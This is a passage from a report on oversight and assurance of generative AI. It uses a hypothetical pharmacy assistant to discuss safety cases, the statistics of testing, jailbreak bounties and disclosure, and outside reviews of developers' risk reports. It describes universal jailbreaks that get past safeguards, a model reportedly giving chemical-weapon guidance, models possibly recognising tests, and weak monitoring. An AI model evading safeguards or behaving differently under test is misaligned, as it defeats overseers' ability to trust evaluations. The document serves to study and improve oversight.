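| NIST AI 600-1 | Nobody | None | The organisation itself | Nothing, unless a contract provides for it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek certification | None | A certification body | Corrections, or loss of the certificate |
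| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None, but providers declare accuracy | The provider or an outside assessor, then public authorities | Fines, withdrawal or recall |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | None | The AI Office | Fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Developers set their own risk tiers | The AI Office | The developer must show compliance in another way |
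| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | None | California's attorney general | Civil penalties |
| US bank guidance | Nobody, and it excludes generative AI | None | Bank supervisors, under their general powers | Action only if practices are unsafe or illegal |
| FDA device rules | Makers of software that counts as a medical device | No general figure | The FDA | Correction or recall |

### The pharmacy assistant from proposal to withdrawal

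With so few outside requirements, the chain has to write most of its own process. One complete version could have eight decisions.

1. The product team proposes an assistant that answers adults' questions from the leaflets of medicines the chain sells, and refers questions about pregnancy, children and drug combinations to a pharmacist. The chief pharmacist decides whether this intended use is acceptable. She rejects a request from the marketing department that the assistant also recommend what to buy for a described symptom. That would require judging the customer's condition, and could turn the assistant into a medical device. A lawyer records which rules apply.

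2. The head of purchasing decides whether to rent the model. He asks the developer for its test results, its known weaknesses and a promise of 30 days' notice before any change. RiskTemplate observes that companies building on general-purpose models need such documents for their own compliance. If the chain turned its assistant into a high-risk system in the EU, the original provider would have to share known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out that use. The chain should therefore read the developer's terms before relying on its help.

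3. Pharmacists who had no part in building the assistant run the tests, and the chief pharmacist decides whether it passes. It gives 14 false answers in 1,000, which is within the limit. But an outside tester finds a universal jailbreak after six hours, so the assistant fails and goes back to the engineers. The chief pharmacist doesn't average the two results.

4. After the engineers have repaired it and the pharmacists have repeated both tests, the chief pharmacist decides whether to release it and to whom. Her signature unlocks one exact combination of model, instructions and leaflets. The release software rejects any other.

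5. Every week, pharmacists mark 500 random answers, which takes them 25 hours. With a false-answer rate of 2% they expect ten errors, and if they find 20 or more the duty manager decides whether to restrict the assistant. A system that stayed at 2% would trip this alarm in fewer than 1% of weeks. If the rate doubled, the alarm would sound in about half of them.

6. The developer announces a new model, and the chief pharmacist decides how much testing to repeat. She orders all of it, because an update can weaken a safeguard, as Franco's results for Claude Fable 5.1 suggest.

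7. A doctor reports that the assistant told a patient to wait four hours between doses of a medicine whose leaflet changed to six hours a week ago. The log shows that 40 customers received the old interval. The duty manager decides within the hour to block all questions about that medicine, has staff telephone the 40 customers, and files an incident report naming the cause, which is that nobody had the job of replacing old leaflets.

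8. The chief pharmacist decides whether to withdraw the whole assistant until somebody has checked the other leaflets. She does, and it returns only after another validation and another signature.

The weekly sample would almost certainly have missed the error in the seventh step. The assistant gives 70,000 answers a week, so a sample of 500 would contain one of the 40 wrong ones only about a quarter of the time, and a single error wouldn't set off the alarm. An automatic checker would also have missed it if it compared each answer with the same outdated leaflet. The process caught the error because the doctor had somewhere to report it and someone had the authority to act.

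Withdrawing the assistant would be difficult because customers would still have 10,000 questions a day, far more than the pharmacists could answer. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, argues that companies are reluctant to disconnect a faulty system once they depend on it. They should therefore set the limits for disconnection in advance and have a fallback that they can start quickly in an emergency. The chain might replace the assistant with a page of searchable leaflets and a telephone line for urgent questions.

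### Whether such processes reduce errors

Supporters think a formal process changes who has to care about errors. RiskTemplate (2026) criticises companies for treating hallucination as a product quality problem. It argues that in a regulated business, a chatbot that invents a fee or a contract clause is a failure of governance. Once the chief pharmacist has to sign off on an error rate, someone has to measure it, whereas a pharmacy chain with no process may not even know that its rate is 2%. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* extends the argument to banks that no specific rule covers, since they must still deal with the risks.

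This is a good argument for assigning responsibility, but measuring errors doesn't reduce them. That depends on the checkers, reviewers and engineers whose work the process organises. A company could hold an ISO certificate and an up-to-date map of NIST's items while its checker missed half of all wrong answers. To show that oversight processes help, researchers would need to compare how many errors reach customers at similar companies with and without such processes. No such comparison seems to exist for generative AI.

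Some requirements may also be impossible to meet. In a study of the draft AI Act, the Commission's research centre, JRC (2023), concluded that developers can often make up for weak model security with measures elsewhere in the system, but that some high-risk systems based on emerging techniques might not be able to meet the cybersecurity requirement. If regulators enforced the requirement strictly, such systems would stay off the market. If they didn't, providers would have an incentive to produce documents describing security their systems lack.

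Another objection is that formal oversight is slow. US regulators did not replace their bank guidance for 15 years, and the new version leaves out the technology that banks are now adopting. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years before its first high-risk requirements will apply. The EU's legislators concluded that delays in writing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. American Banker complains that the bank regulators have left bankers to resolve many concerns about AI.

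Breeden makes a related criticism, that validation assumes a fairly stable model, whereas a language model can respond unexpectedly as contexts change. He would make continuous monitoring the main control. A second model would compare sampled messages against a list of statements that should be true of any compliant message, and people would review the doubtful ones. Breeden runs a company that works on such problems, and the second model may share the first one's mistakes. But his criticism of one-off approval is sound, since no test before release could have found the failure in the leaflet incident.

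Slowness is mostly a problem for detailed rules. A requirement to retest after every change works however many versions of a model are released. Since 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, so that a maker can carry out the planned updates without a new application each time. The AI Act's vague requirement for "appropriate" accuracy has a similar advantage, since a figure chosen in 2024 would look far too lenient or irrelevant by now. However, a provider and a regulator can disagree about what "appropriate" means, and a small company may not find out what is required of it until there is a dispute.

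The chain could test its own gates without waiting for research. It could submit a deliberately flawed version of the assistant for validation, such as one with ten altered leaflets, without telling the testers. If that version came back signed, the chain would know that its gate was only a formality.

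## Assurance: what counts as evidence that a system is safe enough

Assurance means producing evidence that lets someone other than the builder judge whether a system is safe enough. For example, a pharmacy chain can plant flaws in its own assistant to test whether its validators catch them, but its insurer, a health inspector or a customer can't see that test and has no particular reason to trust the chain's account of it.

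Test results alone don't show that a system is safe enough. Fourteen false answers in 1,000 could be good or bad, depending on who wrote the questions, who marked the answers and whether future customers will ask about the same things. A safety case adds the missing reasoning in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Someone who doubts the conclusion can then look for a flawed step in the argument.

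### A safety case for false answers

Suppose the chain claims that adults who ask the assistant about their medicines are unlikely to be harmed by a false answer. It needs several narrower claims to support this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of answers contain a false statement | Pharmacists marked 1,000 answers and found 14 false | Customers may ask harder questions than the testers did |
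| Fewer than 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerously false | None yet | A sample of 1,000 is too small to show it |
| The leaflets are current | A program compares them with the manufacturers' versions every night | A manufacturer may publish a change late |
| Staff can block a wrong answer within an hour of a report | A timed drill | Customers may not notice or report the error |

Before the incident with the outdated leaflet, the chain would have had nothing to put in the third row. That was the weakest part of the case, because pharmacists who mark answers against an old leaflet will approve its errors. Writing the safety case might have exposed the problem, since somebody would have had to ask who replaces the leaflets. But this is easy to see in hindsight, and a safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

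The claim in the first row is also slightly too strong. Fourteen errors in 1,000 is within the chain's limit of 20, but an assistant with a true error rate of 2% would make 14 or fewer about one time in ten. At the usual 95% confidence, the result supports an upper limit of about 2.2%. To claim 2%, the chain would have needed 12 errors or fewer.

The second row needs far more tests. If a share $p$ of answers is dangerously false, and each test is an independent draw from the questions customers ask, the probability of seeing no dangerous answer in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

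$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A run of 1,000 tests with no dangerous answers therefore shows only that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.3%, or 30 a day at the chain's volume. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the chain needs about 30,000 tests with no dangerous answers. At three minutes each, that takes 1,500 hours of a pharmacist's time. If one dangerous answer turns up, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so the chain needs about 47,000 tests in total to show the same thing.

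The tests also have to be independent. Rewording each of 300 questions in a hundred ways would produce 30,000 tests, but if the assistant handles one wording correctly, it will probably handle most of the others too. The tests would then provide about as much evidence as 300 independent tests, not 30,000.

### A safety case for jailbreaks

The chain also wants to claim that the assistant is unlikely to give customers dangerous help, such as instructions for obtaining a controlled drug.

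| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a universal jailbreak takes more than 40 hours of expert work | An outside tester's report | The next attacker may be more skilled or know a newer method |
| Account monitoring stops people who keep trying | Staff posing as attackers lost their accounts within 20 attempts | An attacker can open more accounts |
| Engineers can fix a reported jailbreak in two days | Dated records of earlier repairs | The person who finds one may not report it |

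The first row is the weakest part here, and more test requests won't strengthen it much. Suppose one disguise in a million gets past the safeguards. A random sample of 30,000 disguises has a 97% chance of containing none that do, so the chain would probably see a perfect score and calculate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The 3/$n$ bound is correct for requests drawn at random from the testers' collection, but attackers search for a disguise that works.

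Evidence about jailbreaks therefore has to state who attacked the system, for how long, with what tools and access, and what they obtained. The result on false answers holds until the model, the leaflets or the customers' questions change, but the 40-hour result can become outdated without any of these changes as attackers' methods improve. This is why the case relies so heavily on detecting and repairing failures.

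It also assumes that the safeguards are switched on, since even a very good classifier can't protect against traffic it doesn't check. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had previously missed. As a result, the company raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

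### Pilots, government tests and bounties

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government agency IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to produce this kind of evidence for real products. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, which examined the finished applications, not just the models inside them.

The pilot's report, published that May, is mostly practical advice. It recommends that testers first work out which risks matter in the particular use, and expect to write much of the test data themselves because no suitable set will be ready. They should check intermediate steps as well as final answers, which for the pharmacy would mean testing whether the search finds the right leaflet. They should use language models as judges only with care, after comparing the models' judgments with people's. The pilot shows that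 outside testing of ordinary business applications is feasible, but it had no comparison group of untested applications, so it can't show that testing reduced the errors users saw.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for medical products called the AI Airlock, a supervised setting in which makers and the regulator work out what evidence a new kind of device would need. In December 2024 the regulator chose five technologies for the pilot, including a tool that uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from official guidelines, which is similar to what the pharmacy assistant does with leaflets. The scheme mainly produces knowledge about how to regulate such tools. Taking part doesn't amount to approval, and the scheme doesn't show a measured fall in errors.

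Governments also test the most advanced models before release. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the American institute found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their results in November. The tests produced useful evidence, but the release didn't depend on their results. Since then, the British institute's attackers have needed hours instead of minutes to break some models, which is at least an improvement.

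Outside testers can also run out of hard enough tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on past trends and limited information from Anthropic.

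Companies can test safeguards against adaptive attackers with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. These programmes do find flaws, but a bounty that finds nothing is harder to interpret, as Anthropic learned when experts outside its programme broke a classifier system that bounty participants had not. The public often can't see the results, so a bounty can make a model safer while giving outsiders almost no assurance that it is. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training organisation MATS, and Gleave of FAR.AI point out that Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from discussing even resolved ones without the company's consent. OpenAI's equivalent programme puts prompts, outputs and findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

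### Release reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, examines alerts from internal use, and has outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

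OpenAI's reviews apparently don't always end in approval, which eases the obvious worry about such reviews. EconoTimes reports that the company has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could satisfy its own safety standards. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described an earlier delay, which OpenAI had voluntarily reported to the US administration. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that scrutinises OpenAI's corporate structure, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had sometimes had a similar effect.

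A delay shows that someone can stop a release, but not that the reviewers stop the right ones. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what evidence the reviewers saw and what standard they applied. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Those leaders also have to worry about revenue and competitors.

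OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. The documents would cover the dangers of training very capable models, so a pharmacy chain that rents one would still have to make its own case that the model's advice on dose intervals is safe.

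Other developers make similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' published policies. All 12 included some form of accountability, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. But these policies are mostly voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back a promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them.

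### What outside reviewers found in Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a published safety case. One part covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. This is a different problem from hallucination or jailbreaking, but the pharmacy would use the same form of argument. The argument rests on eight numbered claims, several split into sub-claims, and includes a list of its limitations. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that Anthropic has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

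METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low, but their reasoning differed, relying mostly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

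The difference in reasoning affects how long each verdict of "low" risk remains valid. A verdict based on good safeguards may still hold for the next, more capable model, while one based on limited capabilities stops being valid when that model arrives. Readers who see only the shared verdict would miss this difference.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report could not have found this out.

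Reviews can also change the document. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research (AI that speeds up AI development). METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in the ways METR's updated review anticipated. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

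This shows that people with access can find gaps between evidence and conclusion in a 186-page report, which is roughly what an assurance process should allow. It doesn't establish that the reviewers were right.

### A common standard for biological safeguards

Two developers' safety cases are hard to compare when each developer chooses its own tests. Under GovAI's seven recommendations for safeguards against biological misuse, developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often their models refuse harmless requests. They would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is once they do.

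GovAI wants separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. This matters even to the pharmacy chain, which has nothing to do with biological weapons, because figures for a developer's consumer chatbot may not apply to the version the chain rents and connects to its own software.

Developers would specify in advance how safeguards must tighten as a model becomes more useful for biological work, and explain how they reassess those safeguards when someone discovers a new weakness. Programmes for vetted scientists would loosen the model's restrictions and add oversight to compensate.

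GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine results for safeguards such as refusals, access controls and monitoring after release. Each level would indicate whether a deployment can withstand a particular kind of attacker. A single level would be convenient for buyers and regulators, but its usefulness would depend heavily on how evaluators combine the results. If they averaged the results, a system with excellent filters could score well despite having no account monitoring. GovAI describes the framework as preliminary and notes that current evaluations mostly examine model-level safeguards.

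### Somewhere to report a jailbreak

The jailbreak case for the pharmacy assistant assumed that people report the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that they often can't. They say that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

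In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. This is one case, reported by the person who sent the email. But companies plausibly have an incentive not to respond, since a written record that they knew about a danger could help someone who later sues them for negligence.

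Google has argued that jailbreaks don't suit disclosure programmes because fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. When they tried Google's in-product reporting instead, they found they could report a single bad response but not describe a method of attack.

They ask developers for four changes now:

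- Non-disclosure agreements should let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish the criteria by which they grade a jailbreak's severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with one another.

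In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse. It would grade each report by a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once, and keep the details secret long enough for a fix. It would then help the finder publish, and it would release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long repairs take. Those statistics would fill in the third row of the pharmacy's jailbreak case for every developer the chain might rent from.

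Ordinary software security has worked roughly this way since 1988, when the coordination centre CERT/CC began accepting reports of flaws. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though developers don't have to respond. Anthropic has also opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets them publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. The analogy with software is imperfect because a programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, while a retrained classifier may block the reported prompts and still miss similar ones.

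### Cost, secrecy and independence

The 1,500 hours needed for 30,000 tests would deter most pharmacy chains, especially if they had to repeat the work for every new model. Choosing tests better can reduce the hours. Suppose questions about doses and interactions make up a fifth of the total, and only they can produce a dangerous answer. To keep dangerous answers below 1 in 10,000 overall, the chain has to show a rate below 1 in 2,000 among those questions. That takes 6,000 tests, or 300 hours. This only works if the other questions are harmless, which won't always be true. Less evidence can also be enough where the stakes are lower, and common tests would save each company from designing its own.

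Secrecy is harder to deal with. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of material that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

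In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature, at least for the danger of losing control of AI systems. Companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers haven't settled on methods for measuring the danger. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers debate what it means, and that debate could lead to standards.

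How far this applies depends on the failure. A working jailbreak for weapons questions should stay secret until the developer has fixed it, but the developer can still publish how many jailbreaks were found and how long they took to fix. There is much less reason to keep hallucinations secret. The pharmacy chain could publish that 14 of 1,000 answers were false, and describe the mistakes, without helping anybody attack it, though it might lose some customers.

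Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

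Some of this has changed since that essay appeared in September. *Anthropic Gives Six People at METR Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic did have a veto over the misalignment review, which METR had agreed to do under older terms, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

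METR's criticisms are evidence that friendly reviewers can still be frank. But such reviewers still lack authority, because a company that grants them access can withdraw it. A law could fix that by requiring developers to give qualified assessors access. OpenAI has backed two California bills in this area: SB 813, on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. Legislation wouldn't immediately produce enough qualified assessors, and until there are enough, the choice will often be between a reviewer with some ties to the industry and no reviewer.

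### Whether assurance reduces errors

*A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, proposes a six-part governance scheme for banks, built on NIST's framework and a widely used standard for internal controls. In a controlled pilot on 100 excerpts from public documents about financial risk, structured governance cut the hallucination rate from 14.2% to 3.1%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

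The pilot was also small, and it used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, frozen so that changes to the model wouldn't affect the comparison. A bank's supplier, however, will keep replacing the model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and a procedure that caught the old model's obvious mistakes may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

The sample leaves the size of the benefit uncertain. A rate of 14.2% can't come from counting each of 100 excerpts once, so the unit must have been something else, such as statements or repeated answers. Several errors in one excerpt may share a cause, which would make the evidence weaker than the number of statements suggests. For comparison, if 3 of 100 independent excerpts had contained a hallucination, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. The pilot also lacked the pressures of real deployment, such as launch dates, overworked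 reviewers and managers who want a system approved. The study gives some reason to think that structured checks can help, but it isn't enough for a pharmacy chain to expect 78% fewer false answers.

*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026), a review published in November 2026, found little empirical evidence in healthcare. Heydari and Alavi searched four databases and found 2,051 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they had 21 sources. Only five were empirical, and the other 16 were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces.

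The five studies tested models and technical remedies. One compared eight AI systems on four clinical pharmacy scenarios and found that 75% of them overlooked contraindications, the conditions in which a patient shouldn't take a drug. Another tested 150 urology questions and found that a system with retrieval gave better answers than the model alone in 88.5% of cases. A third reported that using a language model as a judge reduced hallucinations by 70% in educational support that was not yet in real use. Heydari and Alavi reasonably recommend human oversight and clear governance, but none of the five studies measured how much either would help.

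The search covered only English-language work in medicine and related education, so it may have missed relevant studies elsewhere. The chain could collect better evidence on its own question without much difficulty. It could randomly send half its customers' questions through the new checks and half through the old ones, then have pharmacists mark a sample of answers from each group without knowing which was which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false answers from 2% to 1%, it would need about 2,300 answers per group, or 230 hours of marking.
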